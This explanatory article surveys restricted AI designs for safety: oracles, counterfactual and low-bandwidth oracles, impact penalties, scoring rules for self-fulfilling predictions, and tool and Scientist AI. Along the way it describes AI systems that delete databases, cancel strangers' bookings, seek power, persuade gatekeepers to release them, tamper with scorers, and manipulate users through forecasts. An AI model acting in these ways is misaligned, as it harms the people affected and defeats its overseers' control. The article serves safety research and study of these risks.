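# Oracle AI, reduced-impact AI and other restricted designs, and why they need coordination

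## What restricted AI designs are and what danger they answer

A restricted AI design seeks safety by limiting what the system does, affects or aims at, rather than by getting its goals fully right. The idea comes from research on superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Some designs only let the system answer questions. Others penalize it for changing the world, give it no goals of its own, or make it search less hard for the best course of action. The reason for all of them is that nobody has worked out how to build everything people care about into a machine, and it may be unwise to count on someone doing so in time.

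Researchers developed much of this theory when such machines were a remote prospect, but the machines look closer now. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), more spending on it (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. They leave open how much the extra computing power will improve AI's abilities, and they count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large organisations of people. But they cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating.

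### How a simple goal goes wrong

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from instructions that sound harmless, such as "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system will probably carry out these tasks as the user intends, by sorting incoming messages or looking for compounds that attack the tumour and spare healthy tissue. A very powerful system has many more ways to succeed. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Both outcomes satisfy the instructions as worded, and the system could reach them without malice or malfunction.

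Repairing the goal by adding conditions requires a list that grows with the machine's power, because each new ability gives it ways to cause harm that the earlier conditions don't cover. The list starts with "don't kill anyone", and it also has to forbid imprisoning people, making them unhappy or taking away their liberty. Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead to penalise the machine for changing the world much at all.

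Small versions of the problem have already occurred. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an AI that ran into difficulty during a routine company task in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and every backup. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The gym case fits the pattern better because the system cancelled the reservations in order to do its job, whereas deleting the database may have been a blunder. Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what someone literally asks for and what they mean.

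Careful wording would not be enough, because modern systems pick up many of their aims in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simple AI learned to open chests with keys. It also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad, a sceptic about AI catastrophe, doubts that such failures grow into disasters, because the examples come mostly from very simple systems and because language models understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that it understands what people mean, but weaker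 evidence of how it would act, because a system can explain in conversation why an action is wrong and still take it in the middle of a long task.

### Agents, utility and expected value

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to halt such systems, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their access to tools such as code, browsers and outside services, which let them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. The distinction is not sharp, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) breaks agency into four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its abilities.

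Decision theorists work with an idealised agent. It has a utility function, *u*, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the expected value of the action, also called its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest sum.

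Suppose a spam filter's utility is 1 for a day on which no spam gets through and 0 for any other day. Careful sorting succeeds on 99 days in 100, so its expected utility is 0.99. Blocking all mail succeeds every day, so its expected utility is 1. A filter that maximises expected utility will therefore block all mail, gaining 0.01 while its owner loses every message. This happens because the utility function leaves out the value of receiving mail, and because maximising means taking any gain, however small, even when 0.99 is good enough.

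### Why most goals favour gaining resources

The argument that a maximiser with a modest goal could do more than local harm rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro argued for this idea in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. These aims include staying switched on and acquiring information, money, energy or computing power. Even a spam filter would catch more spam with more computers, and it would catch none if somebody turned it off.

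In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes this argument precise. From any position, an agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Position A confers more power than position B if A's set contains everything in B's set and at least one more lottery. Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely to choose A than B if its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome, excludes no function and gives zero probability to complete indifference. The agent can also get B's best lottery at A, so A is never worse, and for some utility functions one of A's extra lotteries is better.

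The result is stronger when A widens the agent's options in every direction, so that B's whole set of lotteries lies in the interior of A's. The agent then picks A with probability 1, because it can always improve on B's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. With some idealisation, all-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to this case. Destruction is the opposite extreme, because it leaves an agent exactly one lottery.

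These results predict less than they seem to, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers every option the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can be used to predict what a random agent will prefer. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that likes almost none wants the best chance of getting its favourites. Prediction improves when an agent can gain something close to absolute power, because that is better than nearly every alternative whatever the agent's goal. The theorems are of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world of many comparable powers, where trying to seize control is risky and takes a lot of resources.

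Thorstad objects more strongly to the step from "power would help" to "the agent will seek it, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity". Money would help with most people's projects, but most people do not rob banks, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also challenges the best-known theorem in this area, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their model, an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states, keeping options open does at least as well as entering a state with no exit, such as shutdown. Thorstad's counterexample, "Dreamland", replaces the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. By the same theorem, agents would then tend to enter the network and stay there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is a poor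 guide to behaviour.

That dilemma looks sound against arguments that count states. It does not affect Tarsney's simpler results about containment, because Dreamland holds only a relabelled copy of the options outside it, not the options themselves. But the general objection still stands. Real systems may have scruples, and nobody has shown that their goals resemble random draws. Tarsney concedes the last point but adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

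Restricted designs suit this uncertainty because their builders don't need to know whether the argument is right. Each design changes a different part of the idealised agent. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, has fewer actions to choose from. Reduced-impact AI has a utility function that penalises changes to the world. A quantilizer picks at random from the better portion of ordinary actions instead of maximising. A myopic system counts only its immediate output or reward, so resources gained for later are worth nothing to it. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system for explaining and predicting the world, is supposed to have no goals.

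### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual vocabulary for these systems comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI into four types. An oracle answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. A tool, or tool AI, computes and displays results while people make every decision. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on these types, explains in detail the first three and how they relate.

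In the earlier example of the cancer patient, an oracle asked which compound would shrink the tumour names one. A genie treats the patient and stops. A sovereign with the standing goal of reducing cancer might run laboratories and hospitals for decades without further orders. A tool shows the doctor a ranked list of compounds with their scores.

Grace suggests that the types differ mainly in how far a system's behaviour follows from a set of preferences and in how much continuing say people have in it. Neither difference is sharp. A genie with a broad enough command is hard to tell from a sovereign, and an oracle that supplies blueprints can do what a genie does if people carry them out. In Grace's summary, Bostrom's view is that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they could all ultimately achieve the same things and differ only in how people try to keep control of them.

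It is not obvious which type is safest. An oracle or a genie leaves great power with whoever directs it, and that person may be reckless or cruel. A genie could describe its plan before carrying it out, but Grace points out a weakness in this safeguard. A description of a large and complicated future has to leave most of it out, and a machine that is wrong about what people value cannot reliably choose which details to mention.

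Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected to the assumption that an oracle needs no goals. To answer a hard question, a system must choose what to study, how to process it, and which of countless possible sentences to output. Yudkowsky holds that making these choices is already a powerful search aimed at a narrow target. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, explains the worry that a system with the goal of being correct might have reason to turn everything around it into computers, because more computing power makes answers more accurate. This inference holds if the system chooses actions for their effect on its future accuracy, but not if it merely picks the most accurate answer it can find with the resources it has.

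### Limits from outside and limits in the aims

Builders can restrict an AI system by confining it or by limiting its aims. Confinement, which Bostrom calls capability control, puts barriers around the machine and leaves its aims unchanged. Limiting the aims, which he calls motivation selection, is meant to keep the machine within bounds even if it has the chance to leave them. Confinement depends on the builders foreseeing what the machine could do, which gets harder as the machine improves. A limit in the aims avoids this problem, but somebody has to define it correctly, and a capable optimiser will tend to find whatever the definition missed.

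Isolation and an impact penalty can work together. Armstrong and Levinstein would seal a reduced-impact AI off from its surroundings so that people don't notice it is running and its mere existence doesn't alter the world. They rely on the penalty, not the isolation, to stop the AI from acting.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the main early study of how the two approaches apply to oracles. It argues that confinement is necessary but insufficient. An oracle is useless unless people can receive its answers, so at least one channel to them has to stay open. People act on what they read, and a very capable system could exploit their psychological weaknesses, a danger that, as LessWrong notes, the paper considers alongside physical security. The aims behind the answers therefore still matter, however good the barriers are, and giving a machine the aim of only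 answering questions turned out to have problems of its own. The paper concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Later proposals therefore focused on the answers themselves, for instance by making the oracle choose from a short list of safe ones, or by rewarding it only when nobody reads what it wrote.

### One machine and many builders

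Most of this literature deals with a single machine and the people around it. The main question is whether a system of superhuman ability will stay within the limits its designers set and still do enough useful work to be worth building. This is a technical question, and the answer may well differ from one design to another.

Even if the engineering succeeds, it remains a political question whether a sound design keeps the world safe when many groups can build such machines. Three separate arguments suggest that it does so only if builders worldwide agree on how to make and use them. First, restricted systems may disturb one another, even when each works properly alone. Second, operators (the people, companies or states that run an AI system and decide how it is used) may gain by loosening the limits. Third, a laboratory that builds a careful oracle does not stop another from building a sovereign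 without the same care.

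## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

Besides seeming safe, oracles have a political attraction, which Stuart Armstrong described in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, so what one group called safe would alarm the others. They could still agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong infers that a safe oracle should be far easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, which would help anyone negotiating a common standard. But this specification is short only because it is written in ordinary language, and a machine would need a more exact one.

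### What counts as only answering

Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) examines a proposal that newcomers often make, which is to give the machine infinite negative utility for any effect it has on the world except through its conversations with the programmers. But a running computer always has other effects. Electrons move through its transistors, its hard drive spins, and the moving parts exert a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option therefore has a utility of minus infinity, so the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer one to another.

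A rule that ignores small effects still has to define which effects are small enough to ignore. The permitted effects are also hard to define, because they are supposed to come through answers to the programmers' questions, understood "the way the programmers meant them", and Yudkowsky points out that nothing in physics corresponds to that phrase. A machine that models the world in more detail than people do may also divide it into different objects and events, so a rule written in human categories may not fit the machine's model.

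Armstrong had the same difficulty defining "oracle" itself. A rule about what the oracle may do has to cover the physical machine, exact or slightly changed copies of its code, other code that behaves the same way, and any group of programs that together do what the oracle would have done. Rules that mention time are just as hard to write, because a system that can redefine its own chronology can change what the rules mean.

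Builders can avoid some of this by using hardware to seal the machine in a box with one output channel, so that it can act only by choosing an output. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes for the sake of argument that the box is perfect. The machine can then affect the world only through what its answers lead people to do.

### Why a reward for accuracy can favour influence

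One danger is that the oracle persuades someone to let it out. Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI and trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky succeeded in three games out of five, although the gatekeepers would each have received $10 for refusing. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they show that argument alone can persuade someone who is determined to refuse.

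An oracle can also do harm through its answers, even if it stays contained. If investors trust an oracle's stock market forecasts, they will buy when it forecasts a rise, pushing prices up, and sell when it forecasts a fall, pushing prices down. Both forecasts are self-confirming predictions, meaning that they come true because people heard them. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes ask how an oracle would choose between two such answers. If it picks the one with the higher expected score for accuracy, it favours whichever future is easier to predict, whether or not that future is good for people.

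*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be accurate once readers had reacted to it. A common scoring rule penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected penalties for the three forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An oracle choosing among them by score would therefore have no reason to prefer 10 per cent, where the bank probably survives, to 90 per cent, where it probably collapses.

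It is less clear that a trained system would choose its answers this way. Training on historical records does not directly reward doing so, because past events cannot respond to new predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models with the best records, and some of those models would have scored well partly because their predictions influenced events. Or a model trained only on past events might generalise badly to a setting where people react to its predictions.

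### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle can give any of the ordinary outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ or an escape message *e*, which persuades people to release the oracle and so gets it the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward will choose *e*. If the operator always switched the machine off and destroyed its answers unread, *e* would no longer bring that reward, but the machine would be useless and have no reason to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer, and gives useful answers when people do read them.

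The operator asks for the value of *F*, some measurable quantity such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer *o*. Now and then, at random, an erasure event *E* occurs. In that case no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F* to emerge, and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions the operator gives the oracle a reward of zero, switches it off, and only then reads what it wrote. The reward is

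R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule, a formula that turns an answer and an outcome into a number of points.

The choice of *S* matters. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the quantity's true expected value. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard recipe for constructing one from any strictly convex, differentiable function *g*, a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere:

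S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

This works because the expected score is highest when the answer *o* equals μ, the expected value of *F*. The expected score is g(o) + (μ − o) · g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to the curve at *o*. The curve bends upwards, so it lies above each tangent except where they touch. The tangent's height at μ is therefore greatest when o = μ.

With g(o) = o², the score is 2oF − o², which equals the squared-error score −(F − o)² plus F². The extra F² term makes no difference to a forecaster who cannot affect *F*, but it matters once the forecast changes the outcome.

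The erasure event restores the case in which the forecast has no effect. The oracle's expected reward for answering *o* is

E(R | o) = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The first factor is a fixed positive number, so it has no bearing on which answer is best. In the second factor the answer has been erased, so it cannot influence *F*, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) whatever the oracle writes. Since *S* is proper, the best answer is

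o = E(F | E)

This is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the prediction. The escape message gains the oracle nothing, because the reward is already fixed at zero if people read the message, and the message can't persuade anyone if it is erased.

The proof assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer or the device that decides on erasures. If it could, it could earn reward by other means, and people cannot inspect the answers in the cases that count. The proof also assumes that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for the current question. Finally, the design removes the incentive to write a harmful message but does not make such messages impossible, so an untrained oracle trying outputs at random has some chance, however small, of producing one.

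Learning is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from a thousand of them. The operator can speed this up by asking several questions at once and adding up their scores. The answers can be any length, because the safety argument does not depend on their length.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested what such an oracle learns by training one to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. It was a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input identified a company and its output was a predicted profit. If nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* earned 26 − i, so the first company earned 25 and the last earned nothing. If the public did see a prediction *p*, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70 per cent of its undisturbed profit plus 60 per cent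 of the predicted figure:

profit = 0.7 × (26 − i) + 0.6p

The network learned only from erased predictions. Company 20 earns 6 when no prediction is published, so its profit after a published prediction p is 4.2 + 0.6p.

| Published prediction | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, the profit the company would earn if no prediction were published. Publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would also be inaccurate, because the higher figure would raise profits again. The only prediction that comes true after publication is 10.5, the solution of p = 4.2 + 0.6p. Rewarding an oracle for the accuracy of its published predictions would therefore favour that figure, which would push the company's profit 75 per cent above its undisturbed level.

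Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the average squared error during training separately for erased and published predictions. The error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones, and the profit rule implies that the published error could never reach zero. A perfect counterfactual oracle underestimates each company's published profit by 30 per cent of what the company would have earned if no one had seen the prediction. The average squared error across all 26 companies is then about 19.

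The experiment confirms that a network trained on erased cases learns E(F | E) and keeps outputting it when people read the answers. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because a network this simple doesn't model how its outputs influence people and so could not have tried to influence them.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list *L* that its builders judged safe beforehand. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and either word seems unlikely to persuade anyone to open the box. To allow more answers, the builders could estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The estimate is the weak point, because they have to guess what a system far cleverer than themselves could do with a few words.

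A series of short answers can be dangerous even though each answer is safe by itself. Twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any of about a million messages, enough to convey something that no single answer contains. The oracle's reward must therefore be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current answer and not on what later answers achieve. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that splitting a long answer between several oracles can bring the danger back, unless the operator can check and reward each part before asking for the next.

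The list and the reward together define the question. If *L* is a list of shares and the operator wants to know which will do best over the next week, a suitable reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of shares and r(o) is the chosen share's final rank. With five shares, the best earns 1, the second best earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0. Nobody has to put the question into words, so operators can also reward qualities that they recognise only when they see them. Suppose they want to know which of several research projects to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that they fund the oracle's choice together with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle by how much better its choice turns out, even if the comparison is a matter of taste.

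Since people read these answers, the problem of self-confirming predictions returns. Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with it by restricting the questions. The best question is one whose outcome does not depend on the answer at all. Failing that, it should be "top answer preserving", which means that the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still the best once it has spoken. Formally, the list includes a blank answer ∅, and the condition is

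argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where both sides pick out the answer o′ in *L* with the highest expected reward.

The fictional companies also illustrate the condition under a different rule, where the oracle must name the most profitable company. Undisturbed, company 1 earns 25 and company 2 earns 24. If being named raises a company's profit by 3 per cent, naming company 2 lifts it only to 24.72, so company 1 is still the only correct answer. If being named adds 10 per cent, naming company 2 lifts it to 26.4, which puts it first. The oracle could then name either company and be right, and its answer would decide which one came first. To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs to know roughly how strongly people will react to the answer, which may be as hard to find out as the answer itself.

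Even when an oracle must choose from a safe list of answers, its choice can be harmful. In 2013, Armstrong had already considered an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and warned that its answers could still push human development in a particular direction. For example, a series of truthful-looking verdicts on which technologies will succeed could strongly influence which ones people build.

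### Questions that neither design can take

Neither design can safely predict what will happen after people read its answer if the outcome depends heavily on that answer. The low-bandwidth oracle might choose the outcome, and the counterfactual oracle answers a different question. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual answers in general because they assume that nobody reads them, which anyone reading one knows is false. The objection matters less when the answer is meant as a warning. A health ministry, for example, may want to know how many people would fall ill if nobody were warned. But the objection is serious for an investor who wants to know what company 20 will earn.

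Inventions and plans, which are much of the reason for wanting a superintelligence, are also out of reach. A design for a new drug is too long for a list of approved answers. The counterfactual oracle could write one down, but in an erasure event nobody would read the design, make the drug or test it, so the automatic system would have nothing to score. An operator could instead ask the oracle to predict what a team of chemists will publish next year, since the published paper can be compared with the prediction. This gives early access to work that people would have done anyway, which is useful but far short of superhuman invention.

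Operators can ask about existing treatments, such as whether a drug works, but somebody has to run the trial even when the answer is erased. Otherwise, the oracle has no incentive to answer correctly. Both designs also need the outcome to be known before the episode ends, so a question about the next century provides no reward for training.

Using a counterfactual oracle also takes some self-restraint. After an erasure, the operator must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which is the influence erasure was meant to exclude. Rubi and Johannes think operators will be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again, because they wanted the answer. Information about the hidden prediction could then leak into the world and corrupt what the oracle learns. This rule will be harder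 to keep when the question is more urgent.

### Why training does not settle which oracle one gets

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove which answer earns the most reward. They do not prove that training produces a system that chooses answers because they earn the most reward, and Rubi and Johannes argue that it may not. Suppose a developer trains a predictor on historical data. Its predictions affected none of the recorded events, so the data fit both a factual oracle, which predicts the world as it will be after its answer, and a counterfactual oracle, which predicts the world as it would have been without it. The data also fit a system that expects some oracle to make a prediction but does not identify itself as that oracle. All three can score equally well in training and then behave differently in use.

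The data also don't show how far ahead the system looks. A myopic oracle treats each question on its own, while a non-myopic one might try to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive, and so steer people towards asking many easy ones in quick succession. If it tried to minimise its total error, it would do better to discourage questions altogether. A third uncertainty is whether the system considers only the effects of its answer. An "acausal" oracle also considers what its choice reveals about the choices of similar systems, including its own past and future copies. These copies could cooperate over many questions even if each were rewarded for only one answer, which would undo the protection that episodic reward is meant to give.

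Random erasure removes part of this uncertainty. The erased questions are a random sample of the ones people ask in earnest, and the oracle cannot tell beforehand which ones will be erased. It therefore practises predicting the silent world under the same conditions in which people will use it. But an oracle can predict an imaginary world and still care about the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows that the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. A non-myopic counterfactual oracle could likewise distort its answers to influence which questions it is asked next.

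They argued that an oracle would be safe if it had "consequence-blindness", meaning that it chooses its prediction without regard to any effect the prediction may have. They knew of no way to train for this property. They thought it plausible that training makes oracles myopic by default, but had no way to guarantee or check this.

The argument also gives a reason for optimism. Suppose two forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, one giving A an 80 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent. The first has the better expected score because its outcome is more predictable, so an oracle that maximises its score will choose it. An oracle that has learned to report its estimates has no such preference. Both must work out the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also do a further calculation that brings no benefit in training. Training may therefore favour the simpler, honest system. This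 is a reasonable guess about a tendency, but a weak basis for trusting a superintelligence, and the proof about E(F | E) does not strengthen it.

Choosing another imaginary world does not avoid the problem. An oracle could predict a world in which it does not exist, but people there would want answers and would probably build another oracle. It could predict a world in which oracles are impossible, but that world would differ so much from the real one that many predictions about it would be useless, and no training cases could come from it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead has the system plan inside a world model that its designers have deliberately made different from reality, so the designers decide which world it plans for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's Scientist AI, still recommends the basic idea of asking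 for predictions as though the output would be deleted immediately.

### Scoring predictions that change the outcome

More recently, researchers have assumed that people will read the prediction and have looked for a scoring rule that rewards honesty anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They write *f(p)* for the probability that results from announcing *p*, so an honest forecast is a fixed point, a value for which f(p) = p. In the company experiment, the fixed point is 10.5, not 6.

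Ordinary proper scoring rules do not reliably reward fixed points, even when there is only one. Suppose 70 per cent is the only forecast of some event that would be accurate once announced, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the event's true probability by a quarter of a point. Under the squared-error rule, a forecaster who announces 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.21. Announcing 80 per cent raises the true probability to 72.5 per cent and lowers the expected penalty to 0.205, because the event becomes more predictable and this reduces the penalty by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds to it.

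Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case of this kind. They also show that, for a broad class of smooth reactions drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In 948 cases they simulated, each with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about, on a scale where two conflicting certainties are about 1.41 apart.

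If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. But the rule has to reward precision far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

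They found it more promising to change how the system learns. The trainer treats the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then observes the new outcome and repeats. For company 20 the forecasts run 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. The system ends up giving honest forecasts without having searched for outcomes that are easy to predict. The starting point, rather than a hidden aim, decides which fixed point the system reaches, and nothing ensures that it is the better one. In the bank example, a process that begins below 60 per cent settles at 10, and one that begins above 60 settles at 90.

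*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes penalising the forecaster for only one part of the expected squared error, the gap between the forecast and the true probability. The other part comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. For the forecast of 80 per cent, the two parts are about 0.006 and 0.199. For the honest forecast they are 0 and 0.21, so it gets the lower penalty when only the gap counts. The operator has to estimate the true probability from outcomes, and the method needs at least two observations for each condition under the same forecast. It could work for a treatment given to many patients, but hardly for a single election or war.

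Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic in which officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing prevents those cases. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one leads officials to prevent the cases and a low one lets them happen. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials do.

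Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to manipulate the user, which Othman and Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both rates truthfully, the user chooses the first action and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the first action a success rate of only 20 per cent, the user chooses the second, whose outcome is more predictable, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out such incentives in general. Rewarding the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the user would help, but somebody would have to write down what the user values, which restricted designs were meant to avoid.

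Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user towards a case that is easy to predict, because the others can predict it just as easily. If all the predictors know the true probabilities and the user goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, the user chooses the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee that result, so honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

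In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training made the predictor more accurate about the actions people took. But its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the benefit to the user levelled off. Under competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept improving, and the same method could remove most of the manipulation from a model that had already learned it. This is the most encouraging experimental result on the problem, though the theory assumes that the predictors share the same information, and one operator has to set all their scores.

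The problem is still open. One of the fundamental difficulties with oracles listed in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) is that their advice can change the outcome it is meant to inform. Heitzig doubts that this influence should be removed, because people consult an oracle to act on its answers. Heitzig sees the danger in letting the oracle choose among several answers that would each come true if given. In the main example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and 10, 80 and 90 per cent would all be self-confirming, so choosing which one to give her is a decision about her future.

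Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The set is the smallest one that stays correct however the reader narrows it down, and every value in it results from some such reading. The rule gives a simple interval if announcing a higher figure never lowers the outcome, and announcing a range never produces a reaction outside those its individual values would produce. The interval runs from the outcome with no information to the self-confirming value that repeated questioning would reach. For company 20 this means "between 6 and 10.5", which includes both the counterfactual answer and the self-confirming one. In the start-up example, however, if her chance with no information is 40 per cent, the smallest set contains the 10 per cent answer and omits the two hopeful ones. A more even-handed version of the rule includes all three, so the oracle would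 tell her that her chances are between 10 and 90 per cent.

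## Tool AI and Scientist AI: predictors built without goals

An oracle that is rewarded for its answers may have an incentive to influence the events it predicts. Another approach is to build a system that has no goals, not even accuracy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

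### Tool AI

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. Karnofsky understood an oracle as a machine that does have a utility function and that people keep in a box because they don't trust it. A tool doesn't need a box because it has no goal that getting out would serve.

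*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, in which tools and agents both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows a person what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score highly on P.

Suppose someone asks such a machine how to prevent human suffering, and it returns two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone reading the list would reject the first plan. This human check is weaker when a plan has thousands of steps and the summary leaves out a harmful detail. Grace found the same weakness in asking a genie to describe its plans. The machine also still maximises P, so its top-ranked plan may sacrifice something P omits. Google Maps avoids the problem largely because the routes it chooses between are all fairly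 harmless.

Someone can also turn a tool into an agent just by connecting it to a program that carries out the action the tool ranks highest.

### Theories and probabilities

Bengio's Scientist AI goes further than tool AI by not ranking actions. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a system that understands the world without preferring one outcome to another. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare it to the laws of physics, which predict an apple's fall the same way no matter who is underneath.

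*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Bengio's team argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can only give probabilities and is meant to have no goals.

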